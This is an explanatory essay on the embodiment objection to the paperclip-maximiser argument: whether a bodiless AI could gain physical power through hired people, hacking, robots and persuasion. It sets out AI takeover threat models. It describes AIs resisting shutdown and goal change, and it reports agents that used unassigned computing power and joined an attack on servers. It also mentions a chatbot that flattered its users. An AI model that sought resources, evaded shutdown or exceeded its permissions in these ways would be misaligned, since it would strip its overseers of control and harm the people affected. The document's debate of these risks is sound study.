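# The embodiment objection to the paperclip maximiser: could an AI turn the physical world into raw material?

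## The paperclip scenario and the physical steps it assumes

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is far more capable than any person, and it turns the Earth, including people, into paperclips and the factories that make them, then moves on to the rest of space. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that an AI can be dangerous without hating anyone, just because its goal leaves people out.

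The embodiment objection is that the paperclip story skips the hard part, which is acting on the physical world. A program has no hands, and it runs on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. Any plan it formed for the physical world would depend on mines, factories and power stations that take years to build. Objectors conclude that an AI would lack the physical means to do what the story describes, or would get them only slowly. People who think the risk is real reply that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, could still gain physical power. The two sides often have different parts of the story in mind, so it helps to look at how the story arose and what exactly it assumes.

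### Where the story comes from

An older relative of the story has mathematics where the later one has stationery. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested that an AI with the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. (The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.)

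The earliest known public mention of the paperclip idea is in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. While describing hostile AIs, he mentioned in passing a computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the best-known version in a conference paper in Baden-Baden. It is unclear who had the idea first. Bostrom must have written his paper before the conference, and Yudkowsky believes he sent an even earlier message. He offered a $200 reward for that message in 2023, but nobody has publicly produced it.

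Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips twice. He first used them to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. He later used them to show what might happen if well-meaning programmers got the goal wrong. The AI might transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Both examples were about motives, and he concluded that a superintelligence's first goal should be chosen with great care. He described his treatment as a cartoonish sketch of a few ideas, and has since stressed that he does not expect the scenario as such to happen.

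According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI-risk debate takes place, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The entry also records Yudkowsky's later account of what he had meant, in which the designers give the AI some quite different goal and its internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary to people, such as tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. The difference matters a little for the physical question, because ordinary steel mills can supply wire for paperclips, whereas molecular squiggles require manufacturing at the molecular scale from the start.

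The image caught on quickly. By February 2004 Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re*, was arguing with another list member, Keith Henson, over an AI that turns everything in sight into paperclips. Henson was answering the claim that the AI's goal stays constant and learning only makes it better at achieving that goal. He suggested that such an AI might begin to think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers and end up making magnetic media. The paperclip scenario depends on the goal staying constant, since an AI that drifted into making office supplies in general would be a different problem.

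Bostrom explained how the AI gets from a computer to a planet of factories by listing technologies it could develop. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he thought it likely that the first one would soon develop any technology people could already foresee. His list included mature molecular manufacturing, weapons probably able to disarm a nuclear power, and space probes that reproduce themselves. He also thought that a system confined to a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it, and that roughly human-level AI might become superintelligent within days. For molecular manufacturing he cited Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and did not argue the point himself. That is reasonable in a short paper about motives, but it means that objectors are challenging something the paper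 assumed.

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the fullest early account of why an AI would seek the planet's resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture on what he named the "basic AI drives", uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so shutdown scores very badly by its goal and the robot will act to prevent it. If someone changes its goal, it will win fewer games, so it will guard the goal too. Space, time, free energy and matter all let it pursue chess further, and its goal doesn't count the harm to others in getting them.

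Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that behaves as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function. He reasoned that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up petrol, and others can repeatedly take money from them. A machine able to inspect its own design would have reason to remove such flaws. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later paper on his site, added that a chess-playing robot would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire chess tutors, and that it might protect itself with copies in many places or with proxy agents. The idea therefore included acting through paid people, so a reply to the embodiment objection that begins with hired help is not a late addition to save the argument.

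### Six steps from a goal to a planet of paperclips

Resource conversion means turning matter and energy that now have other uses into inputs for an AI's goal. The paperclip scenario ends in resource conversion on a planetary scale only if six conditions hold.

1. The AI has an open-ended goal, so that no number of paperclips is enough.
2. Resources are a means to the goal, and the AI seeks them for that reason.
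3. The AI has some way to act on matter. It might use actuators (motors, valves, robot arms, any device that turns a signal into physical action), or people who do what it asks.
4. The AI has or can build machines that copy themselves without human help.
5. The AI and its machines can outgrow people or defeat them, since people would try to stop the process.
6. Physics permits conversion at scale: there is enough energy, the ore is within reach, and the waste heat has somewhere to go.

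The first two items are about the AI's goals. The embodiment objection is to the other four, which are about what the AI could do.

These steps need not happen in a fixed order. An AI might defeat people first and build self-copying machines afterwards, or it might build quietly and never need to fight. It might also find much of the machinery already in place. The LessWrong wiki describes a variant with no sudden leap in intelligence, in which society has already automated most of its work and an AI of fairly modest general ability takes over the rest with some narrow trick. The embodiment objection is somewhat weaker in that variant because people have already built the machines the AI needs to act physically, but this applies only once such a society exists.

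The same goal in a weaker agent shows how much the last four items matter. An older entry, the LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, describes an AI of roughly human intelligence that might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. These activities are on the scale of a small business. To end the world, the AI would need greater capability but not a different goal, and a good part of that capability is physical.

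### Would it seek resources in the first place?

Another objection, unrelated to bodies, is that the second item does not hold in the strong form the argument needs. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that proponents often state as one. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

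Only the strongest of the three claims supports the fear of takeover, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Proponents have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, treats an agent as moving between states that carry rewards. As Thorstad sets it out, the power of a state *s* is

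Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the value of the best course of action starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because power should concern only the future. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power under most reward functions. They defined "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states, and counting the shuffled versions for which the result holds. Shutdown is a state with no exits, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

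Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes what it shows. He argues that avoiding shutdown is far less drastic than seizing the world. Designers could also add a large, closed network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing except count sheep, and the theorem would then favour entering that network and never leaving. If a sensible agent would not do this, the number of available options is a poor guide to what sensible agents do. The theorem also counts across shuffled rewards, which reveals little about a particular agent with particular training. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, and the fact that someone could swap those values on paper does not mean he is close to becoming a robber.

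J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher who works on decision theory, comes to a related view by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He finds some bias towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices open, but not the near-certainty that proponents had expected. He would give no better than even odds that the agent acts to promote its own survival. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies on the proponents' behalf that the argument doesn't need randomly selected desires. Suppose an AI has any goal that requires it to keep running for a while, treats that goal as settled, and sees nothing to learn from being overruled. The possibility that people will step in then lowers the expected attainment of the goal, so anything that makes stepping in less likely has value for the AI. Clark concedes that this establishes the direction of the incentive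 but not its size, and so doesn't amount to a prediction. He also accepts that an AI genuinely unsure of its goal could have reason to defer to people.

Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the problem with the plan, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act in the middle of a hard task. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that in July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI used outside computing capacity that nobody had assigned them and joined an attack on another company's servers, which they recognised was out of bounds. This is relevant to whether AIs seek resources, but hardly at all to whether they could move matter.

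The critics' arguments apply less to the paperclip maximiser than to AI in general. Thorstad's bank robber stays honest because he has other values, and the maximiser by stipulation has none. If its only goal is open-ended, it nearly follows that it would seek resources. The critics question whether anyone would end up building such a single-minded machine, which is a question about the first item on the list and about training methods. The embodiment objection concerns what such a machine could do to get resources, assuming it exists and seeks them.

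### Four objections under one name

The claim that an AI "has no body" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

The most ambitious version of the objection holds that real intelligence requires a body. On this view, understanding grows out of living and acting in a world, so a program trained on text can at best imitate it, and the superintelligence in the story never arrives. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which Thorstad lists among the works that question whether anyone can build sufficiently powerful systems, takes a related position. This version has become harder to defend. Minsky's example of a task that might call for a planet of supercomputers was the Riemann hypothesis, and a program without a body has now helped to prove it. A defender can answer that mathematics is unlike practical skill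 in the physical world. That may be right, but it replaces the claim about intelligence with one about skill with objects, which is a much narrower obstacle.

A second version of the objection accepts that the AI is intelligent but denies that intelligence amounts to power. This is the most familiar form, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued it at essay length. It challenges the AI's means of acting on matter, so whether it succeeds depends on what an AI could get done through people, money and machines that belong to somebody else.

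A separate objection is that an AI would depend on people to keep it running. It could have thousands of people doing its bidding and still need them, because chips wear out, power lines come down, and there is no self-copying machinery today that can make all the parts of its own replacement. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. Persuading a technician to connect a robot arm would answer the objection that an AI has no hands, but would do almost nothing to end its dependence on people.

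Another objection is that the physical world is slow and limited. Even a fully automated industry would have to dig, smelt, ship and test, so it would take time to grow, and at some point it would run short of energy or of ways to shed heat. These limits affect whether machines could outgrow people before people reacted, and whether converting a whole planet is possible at all. Both are matters of degree that can be estimated numerically. The objection can mean that conversion would take thirty years or that it could never happen, and these claims call for very different responses.

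### Taking control and converting the planet

The story also combines two conclusions. The weaker is takeover or extinction, meaning that AI systems take lasting control of the world from people, or people die out. The stronger is that an AI converts the planet. Bostrom describes them in separate passages of the same short paper, and the first passage does not depend on the second. In the first, a superintelligence might kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. In the second, it turns the Earth into factories.

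The stronger conclusion needs all six items on the list, but the weaker one, takeover, needs far fewer. Takeover does not require physics to allow conversion at scale, since an AI could hold lasting control of a world that looks much like the present one. It may not require self-copying machines either, as long as people keep running the power stations. Clark describes such an outcome, in which an AI leaves people alive and well, with their authority intact on paper, but has arranged matters so that they can never use it. The goal does not have to be open-ended, because an AI with a large but finite task could still have a reason to prevent people from interrupting it. How bad such outcomes would be is a separate question, and Thorstad points to work by the philosopher Adam Bales arguing that many kinds of disempowerment fall well short of catastrophe.

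An AI could in principle cause human extinction and then stop working a few months later when the power grid failed. A paperclip maximiser would have strong reason to avoid this, because it needs power to make paperclips. Its dependence on people therefore protects them from it, but only until it can do without them. The remaining dispute over the dependence objection is about how far off that point is.

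The embodiment objection is strongest against the claim that an AI could turn the whole planet into paperclips, because every physical limit counts against that claim. Objectors sometimes wrongly treat AI takeover as refuted too, although most of those limits do not apply to it. Proponents make the opposite mistake when they argue for the modest claim that an AI could gain control, then rely on the image of a dismantled Earth instead of arguing that an AI could do that as well.

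## The case that intelligence alone gives no power over matter

The people who have argued this at length mostly accept that machines could become cleverer than people. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that a smarter-than-human AI could well appear before 2045. Timothy B. Lee finds it plausible that AI systems will one day improve their own code, with millions of virtual programmers doing the work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. But they all dispute that thinking well is enough to get things done in the physical world.

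Lee set out the objection most fully in May 2023, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about machines gaining power over people. Lee points out that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which had persuaded many people of that danger, spends less than three pages on how a takeover would work in practice. Bostrom kept this short because he thought the details unknowable and expected a superintelligence to find a better plan than any person could. Lee replies that the argument therefore rests on the intuition that more intelligent things always end up more powerful, and he tests that intuition against cases where someone has had to turn knowledge into power.

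### The bomb and the man who thought of it

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. Lee infers that an AI with an idea for a superweapon would also need a great deal of help, and would find it hard to keep control of the weapon afterwards. He expects the same of molecular machines, if they are possible at all. The first ones would probably take skilled engineers, large laboratories and a lot of capital, as chip factories do now, and an AI would have to organise all this in secret.

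The historical record supports both of his points. Most of the project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only a small part on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. Even if thinking had been free and unlimited, most of the costs would have remained. Szilard also lost control of his idea. In July 1945 he organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms, but it never reached the president.

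On the other hand, the bomb was built. Szilard had no money or authority, but he helped to set a state's industry to work on his idea because the state wanted the result for its own reasons. An AI might do the same and keep more control than he did. The army could do without Szilard once other physicists understood the idea, but it would have more trouble doing without an AI that had written the weapon's software and was running the plants. Nobody has to put an AI in that position, but Szilard's story gives no reason to think everyone would refuse to.

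### Tools that need other tools

In Lee's next example, there is no state to help. A time machine sends an expert on modern weapons back 100,000 years, to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. He knows how a gun works, but he has no steel, machine tools or gunpowder, and he would starve or the Neanderthals would kill him long before he could make a gun.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, had made much the same point in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb. His example was *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about a group of castaways. One of them, the Professor, is a great scientist who can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group still cannot build a boat. Cegłowski guesses that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again.

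In this argument, intelligence alone gives no power over matter because every tool depends on other tools. Lee takes this point from the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who observed that modern industry needs actuators of every size, from an oil refinery to a scanning electron microscope, and that each depends on another layer of tools. Lee argues that intelligence gave humans power mainly by letting them form larger societies. A large society could support full-time miners and metalworkers, which gave it better weapons than its neighbours. Today there are thousands of such specialisms, and roads, pipelines and cables each have a workforce with its own skills and equipment. Cegłowski similarly describes intelligence as spread across a civilisation and its culture.

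This argument is convincing about a lone mind with nothing around it, but an AI would start in a world that already has refineries, electron microscopes and gun shops. Unlike the time traveller, who cannot get a gun because none exists, the AI would need to use a refinery that somebody else owns, a problem people deal with all the time, usually by paying.

The comparison is also between one man and a tribe. Modern humans as a population outlasted the Neanderthals tens of thousands of years before anyone had a gun, though researchers still disagree about why. If power comes from numbers and specialisation, as Lee argues, then many copies of an AI, each working at a different trade, look more like a society than a castaway. In a modest demonstration in May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen AI agents working together had written an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with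 three colleagues, objected that the "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines, that students often write toy operating systems, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted it as further evidence that teams of agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

However, copying an AI multiplies a specialist's skills but not the equipment the work requires. A metallurgist needs a furnace, and a million copies would have to share the furnaces that exist. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for barely touching on the risks of scale, which come from AI doing things in greater volume and at greater speed than was possible before. The criticism is fair for work that consists of messages and decisions, such as the article's example of screening job applicants.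 Where the work requires a furnace, the AI can still plan and schedule better than people do and can probably get more out of each furnace, but any further increase in output requires someone to build more furnaces.

### Cats, emus and co-conspirators

An AI that cannot supply its own tools has to get their owners to do what it wants, and Cegłowski doubts that intelligence would help it much. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can study the cat's motives for as long as he likes, but he cannot make it go in if it does not want to. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI on a server would be in a similar position, with only words to work with. Einstein could use his arms but would do little better, because he would have to rely on force rather than intelligence, and the cat could fight back. Organised groups can fail as well. In the 1930s Australia sent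 soldiers with machine guns to kill the emus that were damaging farms, but the emus scattered and the campaign failed.

These examples are partly jokes, but they are worth taking literally, because people do get cats into carriers, using food, a towel or a closed door. People also decide where cats live and whether they breed, so cats live on human terms even if one cat can defeat one physicist. The emu expedition was a handful of soldiers with two machine guns, and bounties and fences later protected the wheat far better. In each case people got their way more through equipment and persistence than brilliance, which supports Lee's view of where power comes from. Less reassuringly, they did not need the animals to agree.

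Cegłowski adds that a very large gap in intelligence might make people harder for an AI to understand, since people are not very good at thinking like cats. This may have been a reasonable guess in 2016, but it fits language models badly because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

Lee's argument about persuasion is more careful. He argues that people trust old friends more than strangers and are more easily persuaded in person than by phone or email. An AI would have no friends or family and could never meet anyone in person. Lee accepts that it might trick some gullible people into sending it money or confidential information. But he thinks it would need people willing to help for months or years and to hide what they were doing from those closest to them, and he finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that sort of loyalty in many people.

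Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar doubt, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that experiments on persuasion rarely test this. In one evaluation of leading models, people only reported at the end of a chat whether they now believed some claim. Other tests in the same study involved a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give money to charity anyway. These results are weak evidence about whether a model could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

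Both arguments are about helpers who know that they are doing something harmful or costly. The Manhattan Project largely did without such helpers. Most of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know what the plants were for, and worked there because the army paid them. A machinist who makes an odd-looking part for a customer is acting in his own interest and has no secret to keep. So Lee's argument works best against plans that an AI could not divide into innocent-looking jobs. It still has some force against other plans, because the army kept its secret with guards, fences and censors, and a rogue AI would start with none of these.

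An AI might also try to seize machines directly, by hacking them. Lee asked a cybersecurity expert at the Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, for the most important attacks of this kind in the previous 15 years. The expert named three:

- In 2010 a computer worm, which many people attribute to the United States or Israel, slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium.
- In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, and utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers.
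- In 2021 an attack on the billing system of the Colonial Pipeline stopped deliveries of petrol to part of the United States for a few days.

Lee found the list reassuring. He wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and ten times as damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to human existence. Three attacks, each with a limited aim, are weak evidence about an attacker that kept coming back. But they do support him on a point that matters more for the paperclip story, because all three attackers stopped or damaged a machine and none got any useful work out of it. To convert resources, an AI would have to keep other people's factories running and producing what it wanted, which is much harder than shutting them down.

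### Experiments take as long as they take

Kelly's objection would apply even to an AI with plenty of willing helpers. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", and he thinks it comes from confusing intelligence with work. He criticises a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how proteins fold. It then emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later it has the parts of a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Kelly argues that not much would really happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

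Kelly argues that no intelligence could learn how the human body works just by reading and thinking about everything scientists have published, because nobody has yet collected all the data it would need. Someone has to do experiments, and in biology these take days, months or years because cells work at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates, but someone then has to check it against the real thing, at the real thing's speed.

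The argument has a simple arithmetical form. If a project needs *n* rounds of experiment, each of which has to wait for the results of the one before, and each round takes time *t*, then the project takes at least

*n* × *t*

however fast anyone thinks between rounds. Intelligence cannot do much about *t* when *t* is the time that cells take to grow. It can do a great deal about *n*, by choosing better experiments, running many of them side by side and noticing what earlier results already imply. To take invented figures, a project with forty rounds of three months lasts ten years, and one with eight such rounds lasts two. Kelly is therefore right that discoveries would not be instant. He accepts that AI would speed up science, but he gives no estimate of *n*, and the objection depends heavily on it.

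The protein example now counts partly against Kelly. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the folded shape of most proteins well, in minutes or hours where a laboratory might need months. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades, so the experiments were indispensable, as Kelly would expect. But the data already existed, and it contained much more information than people had extracted.

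*The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later restatement on The Technium, adds that imagination and persistence often matter more in science than a high IQ. Sometimes the people who succeed are just those who keep repeating an experiment until it works. Kelly presents these as qualities that humans could supply, but persistence is an odd choice because a program left running does not get bored.

Some delays in science also come from human institutions rather than nature. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss new medicines, where AI may well speed up the search for drugs but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this delay as a starting point and ask whether simulation could replace some of the testing or whether regulators could work differently. An AI that did not care about safety would not wait for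 regulators, but it would still have to wait for the cells to respond.

How much this matters for the paperclip maximiser depends on how it expands. People already know how to mine iron ore, draw steel wire and build factories, so an AI that expanded by those means would need little new science. The objection to thinkism would apply to the more exotic technologies on Bostrom's 2003 list, such as molecular manufacturing.

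### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" causes much of the confusion. Nobody has defined it well enough to rank species on a single scale, and in any case they argue that power matters, not intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they have the power to change the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools, which include AI.

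Separating capability from power divides the fear of losing control into two steps. Growing capabilities might give AI systems power, and powerful systems might then escape human control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Their objection differs somewhat from Lee's, whose examples suggest that an AI would struggle to get power over matter even if it tried hard. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people can avoid giving it that power, which is reassuring only if people actually do so.

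They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. They make an exception for chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than play whatever the machine recommends. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, because most do not reward very fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave the rest to people. If more tasks turn out to resemble chess, the human partner will become a formality. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee something close to this, with chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. People would still own such a company, but its factories would make what an AI had advised.

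Their other main argument is that AI will transform the world slowly. The introduction to their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, put the transformative effects on a timescale of decades. After someone invents a method, companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to adopt them and change how they work. Even a critical reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that this is slow where safety is critical, though its author thinks the essay understates how much AI will change. But this slowness is evidence about careful institutions, and a rogue AI need not behave like one. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar distinction about human criminals in May 2026. They wrote that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their case about misuse rests on how well society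 can defend itself, not on slow adoption.

They have since been more explicit about what could overturn the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said that it holds unless there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, where AI automates the research that produces better AI. He took that prospect seriously but was not very worried about it. In November, Kapoor and colleagues still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than progress in capabilities would. Which limit applies matters a good deal for the embodiment objection, because an AI acting for itself could bypass a hospital's purchasing committee but would still need a steel mill.

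### Does a mind need a body?

All of these objections allow that a disembodied machine could be very intelligent, but another tradition denies it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on having a body, having needs and being in a particular situation. A person sees at once what matters in a room because she is there and wants something. She does not get this ability from a list of facts, and Dreyfus did not believe that any set of rules could replace it.

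Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at MIT, reached a similar conclusion by building robots. In papers such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described robots that had no central model of the world and did no planning in the usual sense. One layer of control kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. The robot didn't need a detailed internal picture of its surroundings because it could keep checking them with its sensors. Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce movement and sensing but comparatively little time to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could cope with the world, and that researchers who began with reasoning should have started with sensing and movement instead.

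Cegłowski argues from how intelligent creatures grow up. They begin helpless and need years of contact with the world and with others, and more intelligent species have longer childhoods. An AI would have to learn from events that take seconds or more, and at first would have only humans for company. He suspects that people would have to look after it for decades before it could harm them.

AI developers started with reasoning, which Brooks thought had to wait, and their progress by 2026 showed that he was wrong about the order. The system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis learned without a body of its own or the kind of childhood Cegłowski describes. Brooks still looks right about which part is harder, since machines remain far better at mathematics than at handling everyday objects, and his more recent doubts about robots concern their sense of touch. Dreyfus was also partly right.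 He criticised programs that followed explicit rules, and today's models work so well partly because they learn from examples instead. But they learned without bodies, which counts against what he said about the need for one.

The models still do some things badly. Kapoor and colleagues reported in November 2026 that expert reviewers had clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote when given open-ended research to do. The lack of a body is unlikely to be the reason, because the research was about AI and the agents could do it on a computer. A better defence of Dreyfus is that language models learn from text by people who do have bodies, so whatever grasp they have of weight, heat or hunger is second-hand. They may therefore not understand these things as people do, but that matters less for the paperclip story, in which the AI's plans only have to work.

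If real intelligence does require a body, people who want intelligent machines would have a strong reason to train AI in robot bodies, and many companies are already building robots. A reader's comment on the newsletter Programmable Mutter, which defends the idea that intelligence comes from being in the world, predicts that this would be a very long and winding path. It might be, but developers would only need to succeed once. Unlike a child's upbringing, which produces one adult, training a single robot well would give them software they could copy into as many others as they could build. The claim that minds need bodies also fits poorly with the rest of the embodiment objection, because an AI that needed a body to become intelligent would already be able to act on the physical world by the time it was dangerous.

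## The case that an AI can act through people and machines it does not own

Proponents can accept most of what Lee says about a lone mind with no tools. They reply that an AI connected to the internet would not be alone, because it could act through other people and their machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They answer the embodiment objection on the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They argue that an AI online can do anything a remote worker can do from a computer. When it needs something physical, it can pay people, trick or threaten them, or just ask. They compare it to crime bosses who have run their empires from prison. They also think it may not have to ask, because AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets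 of robots. They even suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of helpers with access to a biology laboratory, though this depends on what such a laboratory could make.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a similar answer in 2022 without assuming a superintelligence. In his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about that should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

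The argument depends heavily on how many copies of an AI could run. Karnofsky assumed for illustration that the first AI able to do more or less any remote job would arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He puts this at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Even if the figure were ten times too high, the argument would not be much weaker, since tens of millions of skilled workers with a common purpose would still be a formidable organisation. In this post he assumes, but does not argue, that they would have a common purpose.

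The comparison with another planet is too favourable to the AIs in one respect, because people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations out of our reach, while an AI's servers sit in buildings that people own, where people can switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way to be safe from shutdown, possibly with the help of human allies. If they relied on allies for this, they would need them from an early stage, and would need them to protect the servers as well as to do odd jobs.

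### Dictators and crime bosses

*Memetic Judo #2*, a LessWrong post on answering the objection, gives a shorter version of the reply and credits it to Karl von Wendt. The reply is that if an AI couldn't change the world much without a body, neither could a human dictator, who cannot invade another country on his own.

Stalin's power did not come from his physical strength, so this is right, but it leaves open why people obey. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. A ruler can do without the loyalty of most people, who comply out of fear or habit, as long as the people who enforce his orders are loyal. Dictators also tend to take over a state that already has an army and a tax office, usually with colleagues they have known for years.

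The crime bosses have much the same advantage, because most of them built their organisations before they went to prison. A better example for Yudkowsky and Soares might be the Primeiro Comando da Capital. Prisoners founded this gang in a Brazilian jail in 1993, and it became the country's largest criminal organisation. In May 2006 its imprisoned leaders used mobile phones to direct several days of attacks across the state of São Paulo. Even so, the founders knew one another in person and could have traitors killed, while an AI would have neither advantage at the start.

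So it is clearly possible to run a large organisation with words alone. It is less clear whether an AI could start one that way, and there was hardly any direct evidence until the last two years or so.

### Crowds, campaigns and errands

Yudkowsky and Soares mention two occasions when language models got people to turn up somewhere. In June 2025, several AI agents in a public experiment called the AI Village invited people to an interactive storytelling event in a San Francisco park. Their goal was an audience of 100, and about two dozen people came, with a human volunteer as host. In October 2024, hundreds of people gathered in Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist, after a website advertised it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a language model caused this without even trying, which is a slight stretch, because people owned and ran the website and used AI to help write its pages.

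Yudkowsky and Soares give more weight to what happened with GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter its users. When OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The model had not been trying to gather supporters, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smarter AI could achieve if it did try.

This is some evidence against Lee's claim that an AI would have no friends, since some users described losing the model as losing a friend. But the campaign's members wrote posts and threatened to cancel subscriptions, which is much easier than hiding something from their families for years. The campaign also had limited success, because OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite a second round of protests.

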